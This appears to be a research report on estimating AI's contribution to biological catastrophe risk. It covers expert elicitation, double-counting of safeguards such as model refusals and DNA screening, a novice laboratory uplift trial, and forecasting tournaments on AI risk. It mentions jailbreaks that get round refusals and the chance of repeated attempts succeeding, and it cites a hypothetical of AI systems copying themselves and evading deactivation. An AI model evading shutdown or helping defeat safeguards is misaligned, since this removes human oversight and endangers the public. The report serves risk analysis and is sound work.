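Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025 and supplied their own values for every parameter. The experts came from a wider range of fields than the survey's experts had. They included a specialist in unconventional weapons, a statistician, a scholar of biological threats and a scientist who builds AI systems for research. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters for the quality of their answers to the earlier survey.

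| | Righetti | Median of the six experts |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a known virus, baseline | 89,000 | 75,000 |
| Same, with AI | 981,000 | 350,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic in a year, baseline | 0.15% | 0.2% |
| Same, with AI | 1.05% | 0.6% |

The experts thus expected AI to triple the risk, while Righetti expected it to increase sevenfold. All eleven reviewers together put the risk at 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. The groups' medians were close compared with the spread within each group, where some people's 90% ranges didn't overlap. The superforecasters' estimate of how likely graduates are to radicalise was about three times Righetti's. Both groups thought the chance of an epidemic after a release depends on who made the virus, while Righetti used one figure for everyone.

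This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because reviewers read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and estimates before giving their own, which probably pulled them towards those figures. Righetti acknowledges the trade-off. The 68 survey respondents hadn't seen the estimates, but they hadn't read the evidence behind them either.

The survey's 0.3% also does not confirm Righetti's 0.15%, because the two estimates cover different events. The survey included accidents, states and large groups, which should make its figure higher, but it counted only epidemics with at least ten times as many deaths, which should make it lower. How far these differences cancel out is unknown.

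### When a safeguard belongs to two fields

In the survey's scenario where AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus, the median expert's estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if two kinds of safeguards were in place. AI companies would keep their models' weights private and guard against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's refusals. Governments would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

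Measuring how much of AI's added risk the safeguards remove requires a further estimate, of the risk with screening but without the AI capability, because compulsory screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI. Compared with the 0.3% baseline, the safeguards seem to remove nine-tenths of the risk AI adds. If screening lowered that baseline to 0.2%, AI would still add 0.2 percentage points, and the safeguards would have removed about four-fifths of its original contribution.

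The result also depends on how well respondents assumed the safeguards work, a question largely outside their fields. One respondent may have imagined safeguards that stop nearly everyone, and another safeguards that a patient person could get past in a week. The assumption that model weights are private is also hard to meet. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that anyone can use and adapt open models in private, beyond the reach of any regulator.

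Dividing the model among panels also creates the risk that two panels count the same safeguard, or that neither does. Suppose an AI system's refusals to help attackers fail 20% of the time. The chain should then include a factor of 0.2 exactly once.

Suppose the machine learning panel includes refusals in its estimate for usable help, and the biology panel, picturing a real attacker with a real chatbot, also lowers its estimate for laboratory success to allow for them. The chain then includes the factor of 0.2 for refusals twice, which gives 0.04, and the estimated risk is five times too low. Alternatively, the machine learning panel may estimate only what the model is able to explain, while the biologists assume that the attacker already has the explanation. Neither panel then counts refusals, and the estimated risk is five times too high. If the risk without refusals is one in 1,000 a year,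 the correct answer is one in 5,000, but the first mistake gives one in 25,000 and the second gives one in 1,000.

Every panel could defend its answer, and none has misjudged how well refusals work. If a second safeguard also fails 20% of the time, the gap between counting each safeguard twice and not counting any grows from a factor of 25 to a factor of 625. Double counting is probably the more dangerous mistake, because people have less reason to check a reassuring number.

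It also matters whether the 20% is per attempt or per attacker. If each attempt has a 20% chance of getting through, and attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Under the same assumptions, an attacker who needs five separate answers and gets one attempt at each has a 0.03% chance of getting all five (0.2⁵). AI security researchers usually measure success per attempt, while the risk model needs a figure per attacker, so someone has to convert one into the other using assumptions about how attackers behave.

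### Signs of the problem in practice

Righetti's model avoids most of this by leaving refusals out. The estimates describe the risk before any new safeguards, and participants in the hypothetical laboratory trial use AI models that answer risky questions. The parameter for real-world obstacles covers screening of DNA orders. A reader can therefore add refusals once, at a known place.

Even so, the effect of DNA screening could be counted twice. The hypothetical trial, which defines the gain in laboratory success, requires participants to buy their own synthetic DNA. If suppliers screened those orders and refused some, the trial's success rate would already reflect screening, and the parameter for real-world obstacles would count it again. Supplying the DNA to participants would prevent the double counting.

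Readers can easily misunderstand the same safeguard parameter, because the report's text defines it as the share of attackers who get past the obstacles, but the summary tables label it as the share "caught or stopped". Only the first definition fits the results. It gives about 124,000 people able to make a virus at baseline, reasonably near the simulation's 89,000, while the second gives about 306,000.

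Reviewers struggled with this parameter too. Five of the eleven questioned how useful it was. One didn't know how to make operational success conditional on laboratory success because the two were "too intertwined", and another worried about a tendency to "double-dip" when the model multiplies everything together. In the larger survey, many respondents to the question about known viruses seemed unsure whether to allow for public health measures, such as quarantine, though the organisers had meant them to. Anyone who later multiplied those answers by a separate factor for the public health response would count it twice for some respondents and once for others. To correct the total, they would need to know how each respondent had read the question.

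### Giving each safeguard one owner

A register of safeguards can prevent most of these mistakes. Before the elicitation, the analyst lists every safeguard, chooses the node that will include it, and names one panel to estimate its effect. The other panels get an explicit assumption in its place. For the five-step model of biological harm, a register might look like this:

| Safeguard | Node that includes it | Owner | What the other panels assume |
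|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and protection against jailbreaks | Usable help from the AI system | AI security researchers | The attacker has the help described in the question |
| Screening of DNA orders | New node: obtaining materials | Biosecurity specialists who know the suppliers' practices | The attacker has the materials |
| Police and intelligence work | New node: avoiding detection | Counter-terrorism analysts | Nobody interferes |
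| Vaccines, testing and quarantine | Epidemic after a release | Epidemiologists | The release has already happened |

Every question should then repeat the assumptions, because experts won't keep a separate document in mind. The analyst would describe someone who has received a specified kind of help from an AI system, has the materials and equipment, and faces no interference, and would ask for the probability that this person succeeds in the laboratory within six months. If the question asked only for the probability that an attacker succeeds in the laboratory, virologists would have to guess what screening or refusals would do.

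To check whether the register is working, the analyst asks each panel to answer once with a safeguard in place and once without it. Only the estimate from the safeguard's owner should change. If the virologists lower their estimate for laboratory success when told that refusals are switched on, they are also counting refusals.

A second panel's estimate should sometimes change, because a safeguard can delay attackers without blocking them. Righetti's rough rule is that half of the remaining attackers give up each time the length of the work doubles. Under that rule, refusals that stretched a three-month project to six months would halve the number of people who finished it, even if everyone could eventually get the answers. In such cases, the register should list delay as an interface variable, with AI security researchers estimating the number of months and terrorism researchers estimating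 the number of people who give up. Blocking people and delaying them until they give up are separate effects, so counting both isn't double counting.

The owner of a safeguard may also need information from another field. The UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have put forward guidance or laws on screening DNA orders. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* warns that designs made with AI tools can get past current screening, although researchers have confirmed that only some of these designs work. The paper also suggests that better screening will probably require AI tools. Biosecurity specialists can own the screening node, but they need AI evaluators to tell them which tools the attacker and the DNA supplier have.

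## A laboratory trial that tested who predicts uplift best (Active Site, 2025–2026)

Nobody can check the estimates for worms and epidemics against outcomes, because those outcomes are rare or have never happened. An experimenter can check estimates for the laboratory node, though, by giving beginners access to AI, putting them in a laboratory and counting how many succeed. Active Site, a non-profit that measures how much AI helps with biological work, ran such a trial in the summer of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and generalists to predict the results before they were in.

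### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 participants. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. One group of 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off.

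The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus. The virus cannot replicate by itself, which makes it safer to study. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives these success rates:

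| Task | Internet only | Internet plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

With so few successes, the result for all three core tasks is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A statistical model they fitted to all five tasks after the fact suggests that AI multiplied success at the core tasks by about 1.3, with a range from 0.7 to 2.35. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a modest one.

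The table also shows why the conditions on each node matter. Multiplying the internet-only group's rates for the three core tasks gives 0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12, or 1.2%, less than a fifth of the actual 6.6%. Part of the gap arises because participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so the 12% already includes that requirement. But leaving cell culture out still gives only 2.2%. People who succeeded at one difficult task were much more likely than the others to succeed at the next. An analyst who multiplied separate success rates from three specialists would have missed this connection between the tasks.

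### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Each predicted the share of participants in each trial group who would complete all three core tasks. The table compares their median predictions with the result and with the rates the trial's designers assumed when calculating the sample size.

| | Internet only | Internet plus AI |
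|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | between the other two groups | between the other two groups |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Designers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median virologist's forecast amounts to about 23 successes in the internet-only group and 31 in the AI group. The actual results were five successes among 76 people and four among 77. Chance can't explain errors that large, because these results are consistent with true success rates of roughly 3% to 14% in the internet-only group and 2% to 13% in the AI group. The superforecasters' 8% for the internet-only group is well inside its range, and their 16% for the AI group is slightly above its range.

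It is less certain that the groups of forecasters really differ. The Forecasting Research Institute reports four comparisons between them, and none is statistically significant at the 5% level. The closest to significance is between the virologists' 40% for the AI group and everyone else's 20% (p = 0.065). The furthest is between the superforecasters' 8% for the internet-only group and the 20% of the two expert groups combined (p = 0.73). These tests compare averages, which a few very high answers can dominate, so they may understate a difference between typical members.

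The Institute also drew repeated random samples from its respondents to see how much the ranking depended on who happened to take part. In more than 75% of these samples, the superforecasters had the lowest medians for both arms of the trial, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists.

The list of the most accurate individuals is stronger evidence. The Institute scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, using a rule that gives better scores to ranges that are both narrow and correct. The top 15 included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the top 15 of the 77 would include no virologists only about 1.5% of the time. But the Institute calls its choice of the top fifth arbitrary, and comparisons chosen after the results are known tend to look stronger than they are.

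All 12 questions also concern a single trial. The participants did worse than almost everyone expected, which favoured whoever gave the lowest estimates, whether or not their reasoning was sound. Superforecasters gave lower estimates than specialists in the 2022 tournament too, so they may tend to estimate low regardless of the question. A trial in which beginners did surprisingly well would show whether superforecasters can also give high estimates when they are warranted.

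### Success rates and uplift

The superforecasters clearly did best at predicting how often beginners would succeed, but it is less clear that they did best at predicting uplift, which depends on the gap between the two groups of participants.

The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would add 8 percentage points, and the virologists' medians imply 10. The observed result was 1.4 points lower with AI, so both groups were wrong by similar amounts. Proportionally, the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling, and the virologists' imply an increase of a third. The virologists' ratio is almost exactly the 1.3 from Hong and colleagues' statistical model. However, that estimate is very uncertain, and the ratio of two group medians need not match what any individual believed.

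This matters for risk models that multiply a baseline by an uplift factor. The virologists would have supplied a reasonable factor but a baseline about 4.5 times too high. An analyst with a measured baseline could use it instead of their estimate and still ask them how much a given kind of advice would help.

### Why the virologists were so far out

People who do laboratory work every day may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The virologists' error for the internet-only group fits this explanation, since that group did not use AI. But the trial's designers, who had consulted experts and run pilot tests, both overestimated and underestimated the difficulty of tasks. They expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet over half of the internet-only group managed it. Cloning and virus production proved much harder than planned. If the virologists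 shared these expectations, they misjudged which tasks are hard for beginners as well as how hard the work is overall. Comparing the forecasting groups' predictions for each task would help settle this.

The virologists may instead have pictured beginners unlike the participants. Most novices they meet are probably students with a supervisor and tested instructions, and the participants had neither. This would inflate the baseline in the same way, so the trial can't distinguish it from forgetfulness. Asking the same virologists to predict how often supervised beginners would succeed, and then testing such beginners, could separate the two explanations. The virologists may also have had less practice than superforecasters at turning a judgement into a percentage.

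A lack of knowledge about trials in general is a poorer explanation. Hong and colleagues cite evidence from social science that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of the treatment being tested. That could be why all the groups expected AI to help so much, but it doesn't explain why the virologists predicted 30% for people without AI. Failing to allow for dropouts wouldn't explain that forecast either. The analysis counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, but even among the 64 in the internet-only group who attended almost throughout, at most 5 (8%) succeeded.

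The virologists' views of AI don't seem to be the cause either. The other 60 respondents had medians of 10% and 20%, which imply a larger proportional benefit from AI than the virologists expected. The virologists therefore seem to have been wrong about beginners, though the evidence can't show what they got wrong.

The overestimate of AI's help at the bench is the opposite of the error in the earlier survey, where most respondents expected AI to match virologists on a written test years later than it did. An analyst therefore can't correct domain scientists' estimates by moving them all in one direction. The errors concern two different nodes: what an AI system can answer and what a beginner can do with the answers. By the time of the trial, forecasters had also seen AI outperform most virologists on the test, and some may have inferred too much from its scores.

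### From the laboratory to an outbreak

The respondents also estimated the probability that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how their estimates would change given different results from a 2026 repeat of the trial. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% for a result in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet-only group succeeded, a fivefold uplift. It was 1.3% for a result in which half of the participants succeeded.

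These answers fit a simple model in which 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3% risk grow in proportion to beginners' success and the other 0.2 points don't depend on it. With five times as much success, the risk would be 0.2 + 0.5, or 0.7%, and with ten times as much it would be 1.2%, close to the median answer of 1.3%. On this reading, the respondents attributed about two-thirds of the risk to things that beginners' laboratory skill doesn't affect, such as accidents, state programmes and people who are already trained.

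Righetti's model, in which AI raises the risk about sevenfold, is more sensitive, but it covers only lone attackers, and its AI scenario includes help with planning. The virus in the trial is also easier to make than influenza.

But the 0.7% reflects more than the 25% success rate. Before seeing the results, the median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and still put the risk at 0.3%. Respondents would also learn from a fivefold uplift in 2026 how much AI helps compared with the internet, and perhaps how fast it is improving. A modeller who wants to use such a trial as an interface variable should ask for the next node's value under several results, as the Institute did, and fix the assumptions about everything else.

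Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Their median forecast of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their estimates, 30 keeping them the same and nine raising them. They lowered their forecasts of how many novices could carry out the full procedure for making a virus by much more. The result changed forecasts for the adjacent node a lot and for the final node only a little, as one would expect if other routes and steps account for most of the risk.

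The range of opinion also narrowed. By then the respondents had seen both the trial's result and one another's forecasts, so some of the narrowing may come from people moving towards the group.

### Newer trials and newer models

Novices get much more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biological problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that access to AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but this is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts scored 22%.

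The novices in that study used models of the same generation as Active Site's participants, so newer AI doesn't explain the contrast. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Even on computer-based tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. They found no gain on a long virology design task, for which every participant received the most important published paper. A forecaster who reasons from an AI system's test score to a beginner's success at the bench has to allow for losses both when the beginner uses the AI's answers and when the work moves into the laboratory.

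Wrong advice accounts for some of these losses. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) used chat logs and notebooks to reconstruct what Active Site's participants did in the cloning task. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But many had requested several alternatives. Only 29 used a workable combination and method in their last attempt, and 12 of these succeeded.

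This makes the hands-on barrier look smaller. By the original figures, 12 of the 56 people with the right plan succeeded (21%), but the corrected rate is 12 of 29 (41%). If all 60 had had a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished, or a third of the AI group instead of 16%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the people who reached a good plan despite bad advice were likely more capable than the rest.

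Rodriguez and colleagues find that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and they expect that new trials could show more uplift. Their reanalysis also splits one node into two that suit different experts. AI evaluators can measure how often each new model recommends a workable plan. Virologists can estimate the chance that a beginner carries it out, though another trial would be a better source.

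No laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models appears to have been published. The newer trials test only written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, describes a study with 527 novices, 139 of them in biology. It found no material improvement in biological plans from access to an unreleased model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small written exercise that compared the company's new model with the existing Kimi K3 and gave no statistically significant result. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

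Gupta and colleagues had technical experts judge whether the science was accurate and complete, and had specialists in terrorism, policing or intelligence judge whether the attacker would avoid detection and manage the practical side. Both panels also estimated the chance that the whole plan would succeed, and the study used the lower of their two average estimates. AI often affected technical and operational quality differently, which a single combined score could have hidden.

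However, nobody carried out the plans, so these success rates are experts' judgements. If the graders misjudge beginners as the virologists did, the absolute rates will be wrong. The comparison between plans made with and without AI is more reliable, because the same kinds of experts graded both without knowing which was which.

A study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, also suggests that AI still helps working scientists less at the bench than elsewhere, although they use it heavily. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks in interpreting laboratory data. GPT-6 Astra does better than its predecessor but still falls short in places. So newer models give better advice than those in the trial, but it is not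 known how much more often beginners now succeed at the bench.

### Using trials as seed questions

Laboratory trials could supply good seed questions for AI risk models because their answers arrive within months and concern a node in the model. General virology questions would have been a poor test of whether virologists can predict beginners' success, which was the judgement that proved wrong here.

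How many people will complete every task is an obvious question to ask forecasters, but one of the least informative. Results from a group of 77 can show that a forecast of 30% is too high when the true rate is 7%, but they can't reliably distinguish between forecasts of 5% and 10%. Success rates for individual tasks are more useful, particularly rates near 50%, where Active Site could also detect differences between its groups more easily. But twelve questions about one trial provide less information than twelve about separate trials, because a forecaster who overestimates beginners will tend to get all the questions about that trial wrong.

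An analyst must also decide how much a forecaster's good score on one node should count at other nodes. The respondents who predicted the trial best had a median outbreak forecast of 0.18% before the results, against 0.3% for all respondents, so weighting by performance would have lowered the estimate by less than half. The middle half of all respondents ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, and the middle half of the best forecasters still ranged over a factor of about 70. Most of the disagreement must therefore concern other nodes, such as attackers' intentions.

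Seed questions from a trial also can't be reused once the results are public, so a steady supply depends on new trials. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million in a METR post (2026) and proposes repeating such trials about every six months. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing an additional AI model adds little to the total.

After learning the 2025 result, the respondents gave a median prediction for an AI group of 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Those predictions are low if newer models have removed as many of the planning mistakes as Rodriguez and colleagues suggest. A repeat in which beginners did much better would test whether the superforecasters' advantage in 2025 came from judgement or from a habit of giving low numbers.

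## Specialists and generalists debate catastrophic AI risk (2022–2026)

Superforecasters also gave lower estimates than specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Unlike in the worm survey, specialists and generalists argued with one another for four months, and the organisers paid them for arguing well. The results therefore show what an analyst can expect from putting both groups on one panel.

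About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats.

### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, describes four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that each contained both groups. Finally, every team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing at each stage. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash.

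Everyone estimated the chance of human extinction and of a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. They also answered some of 45 nearer-term questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024. The organisers kept one question on biological risk out of the main tournament because their funders worried about spreading hazardous information.

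The organisers could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock 2022) presents this as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the people who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because superforecasters scored better by predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' forecasts.

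### Where the groups disagreed

The table shows median estimates for 2100. In the rows on AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
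| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about the same | 1 |

The agreement on natural causes shows that the experts don't inflate every small probability. For asteroids, both groups could start from a known rate of impacts.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, so an AI researcher's pessimism often extended to subjects the researcher had never studied. Karger suggests that people differ in how fragile they think the world is. A specialist's estimate for a single node may therefore reflect a general outlook as well as specialist knowledge.

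The groups were closest in their views of what AI would be able to do. The experts expected advanced AI, which the organisers defined by a long list of capabilities, in 2046, and the superforecasters expected it in 2060. They disagreed much more about the consequences. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%. Karger says people also disagreed strongly about whether regulators would step in and whether progress would be dangerous at all.

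In a risk model, these would be nodes about how governments, companies and economies respond to AI. AI researchers have no special training in predicting those responses, and superforecasters have good records on geopolitics only for forecasts of a year or two, so neither group is the obvious choice to estimate these nodes.

### Four months of argument

The AI experts' median forecast for extinction caused by AI fell from 6% in their first private forecasts to 3% by the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger puts little weight on even this change, because teammates' forecasts were not independent and the experts may have been reacting to news about AI safety. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability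 forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

Some exchanges were unproductive. Karger recalls experts who based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. In others, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had forgotten, and the teammate revised the forecast.

The format probably made persuasion harder. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement complained of slow written threads, hasty notes and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous members. One participant often waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten the details. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

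Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation, that people may look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they can't be proved wrong for decades. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. However, someone who reasons carefully and expects AI progress to accelerate would show the same pattern.

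### A second attempt, with more time

The Forecasting Research Institute next tried an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the risk AI poses to humanity this century. The concerned participants put that risk at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%.

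The participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that by the end the participants largely understood one another's arguments, yet their estimates had hardly converged. Poor communication is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, although nobody has tested whether 1,000 hours would bring the estimates closer.

Participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. They estimated how much each possible answer would change their views. By these estimates, the answer to the best question would narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point on average.

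One question shows why the expected change is so small. It asked whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. For their answers to be consistent, the estimates they would hold after a yes and after a no must average 0.1%, weighted by the chance of each. If x is their estimate after a no:

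0.1% = (0.01 × 1%) + (0.99 × x), so x ≈ 0.09%

The sceptics were almost certain that the result would barely change their estimate. But both groups would have taken a yes as a warning sign and become more worried. They disagreed about whether that sign would appear.

Karger finds better support for two other explanations: the groups expect different things of the distant future, and they disagree about how well societies cope with danger. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Those outcomes include some short of extinction, such as the death of half of humanity with a large fall in wellbeing, so the 30% is not directly comparable with the 0.1%. Even so,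 much of the dispute seems to be about when AI becomes dangerous.

### The first results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. On AI, both groups expected much less progress than occurred, but the experts were closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI systems in fact achieved:

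| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same trend in AI lay behind all four results, so it is safer to count them as one observation than as four. Based on the averages, that observation favours the experts by about 2.5 to 1. An analyst who had trusted the groups equally would now give the experts about 70% of the weight on questions about AI progress.

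On the climate questions, however, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also less accurate on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. In both fields they expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts better on AI but worse on climate technology. Some of their success on AI may therefore come from a general expectation of rapid change.

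Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical individual forecaster. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but didn't beat extending the trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and such questions favour simple rules.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so these results don't show who is right about extinction. The experts forecast test scores better, which is a reason to ask them about AI capabilities but not to adopt their 3% estimate for extinction.

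### How views had changed by 2026

The Institute now surveys a larger panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) aims to track what computer scientists, economists, other experts and the public believe about AI. Superforecasters answer the same questions.

By spring 2026, experts and superforecasters largely agreed about how much AI would change society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose further, from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap.

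On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. Their median forecast is that by 2028 AI systems will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The experts' median is 2030. Both dates are probably too late. The groups expected AI to manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had already passed three hours in May, and going from three hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings.

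The superforecasters also gave the higher estimate for a serious accident or attack. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70% and the experts' was 62%. So superforecasters don't give low numbers to every question, a habit that could have explained their success in predicting the laboratory trial. But the groups' similar estimates for this event don't imply that they agree about one that kills hundreds of millions. In the tournament, which asked about far more severe events, they differed more about extinction than about catastrophe.

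The panel's median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the scenario, two experts who seem to disagree about danger may disagree only about how fast AI will progress. Asking for the probability in each scenario separates the two questions and lets an analyst take the chance of rapid progress from whoever forecasts it best.

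### Why specialists gave higher estimates

The simplest explanation for the gap in risk estimates is that specialists know more. The benchmark results support this for AI progress, and superforecasters have since moved towards the experts' view of AI's importance. But if knowledge of AI explained the gap, the two groups should have been closer on nuclear war, which involves old technology and the kind of politics that superforecasters follow. The experts' estimate for nuclear war was still seven times the superforecasters' estimate. Both sets of specialists could be right, but the similar gap suggests a cause that isn't specific to AI.

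That cause could be who becomes an expert on catastrophic risk, or who agrees to join a tournament about it. According to the full report, as quoted by a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common. The later panel covers a wider range of experts, so it provides a rough check. Its estimates of 2% and 10% suggest an overall figure below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave, even though AI advanced quickly in the years between. This would be expected if the tournament had attracted unusually worried experts, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

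Selection also affected the superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three of them declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend weeks forecasting them. Selection doesn't prove that the worried experts are mistaken, since people who find an argument convincing have a reason to work on the problem. Some good forecasters are worried too, and a contributor to the forum discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* points to Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, whose estimates of AI risk were much higher than the superforecasters'.

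Another explanation is that generalists rely on base rates, or how often similar events have happened in the past. Base rates work well for asteroids, and assuming no change did well on the near-term questions, but base rates are a poor guide when nothing similar has happened before. The absence of AI catastrophes so far is weak evidence about systems more capable than any that have existed. The superforecasters' low probabilities for the benchmark results fit this explanation, as does their large shift after they saw more progress. But the lack of a base rate doesn't make the experts' figure correct, and it leaves both groups with little evidence for correcting their forecasts.

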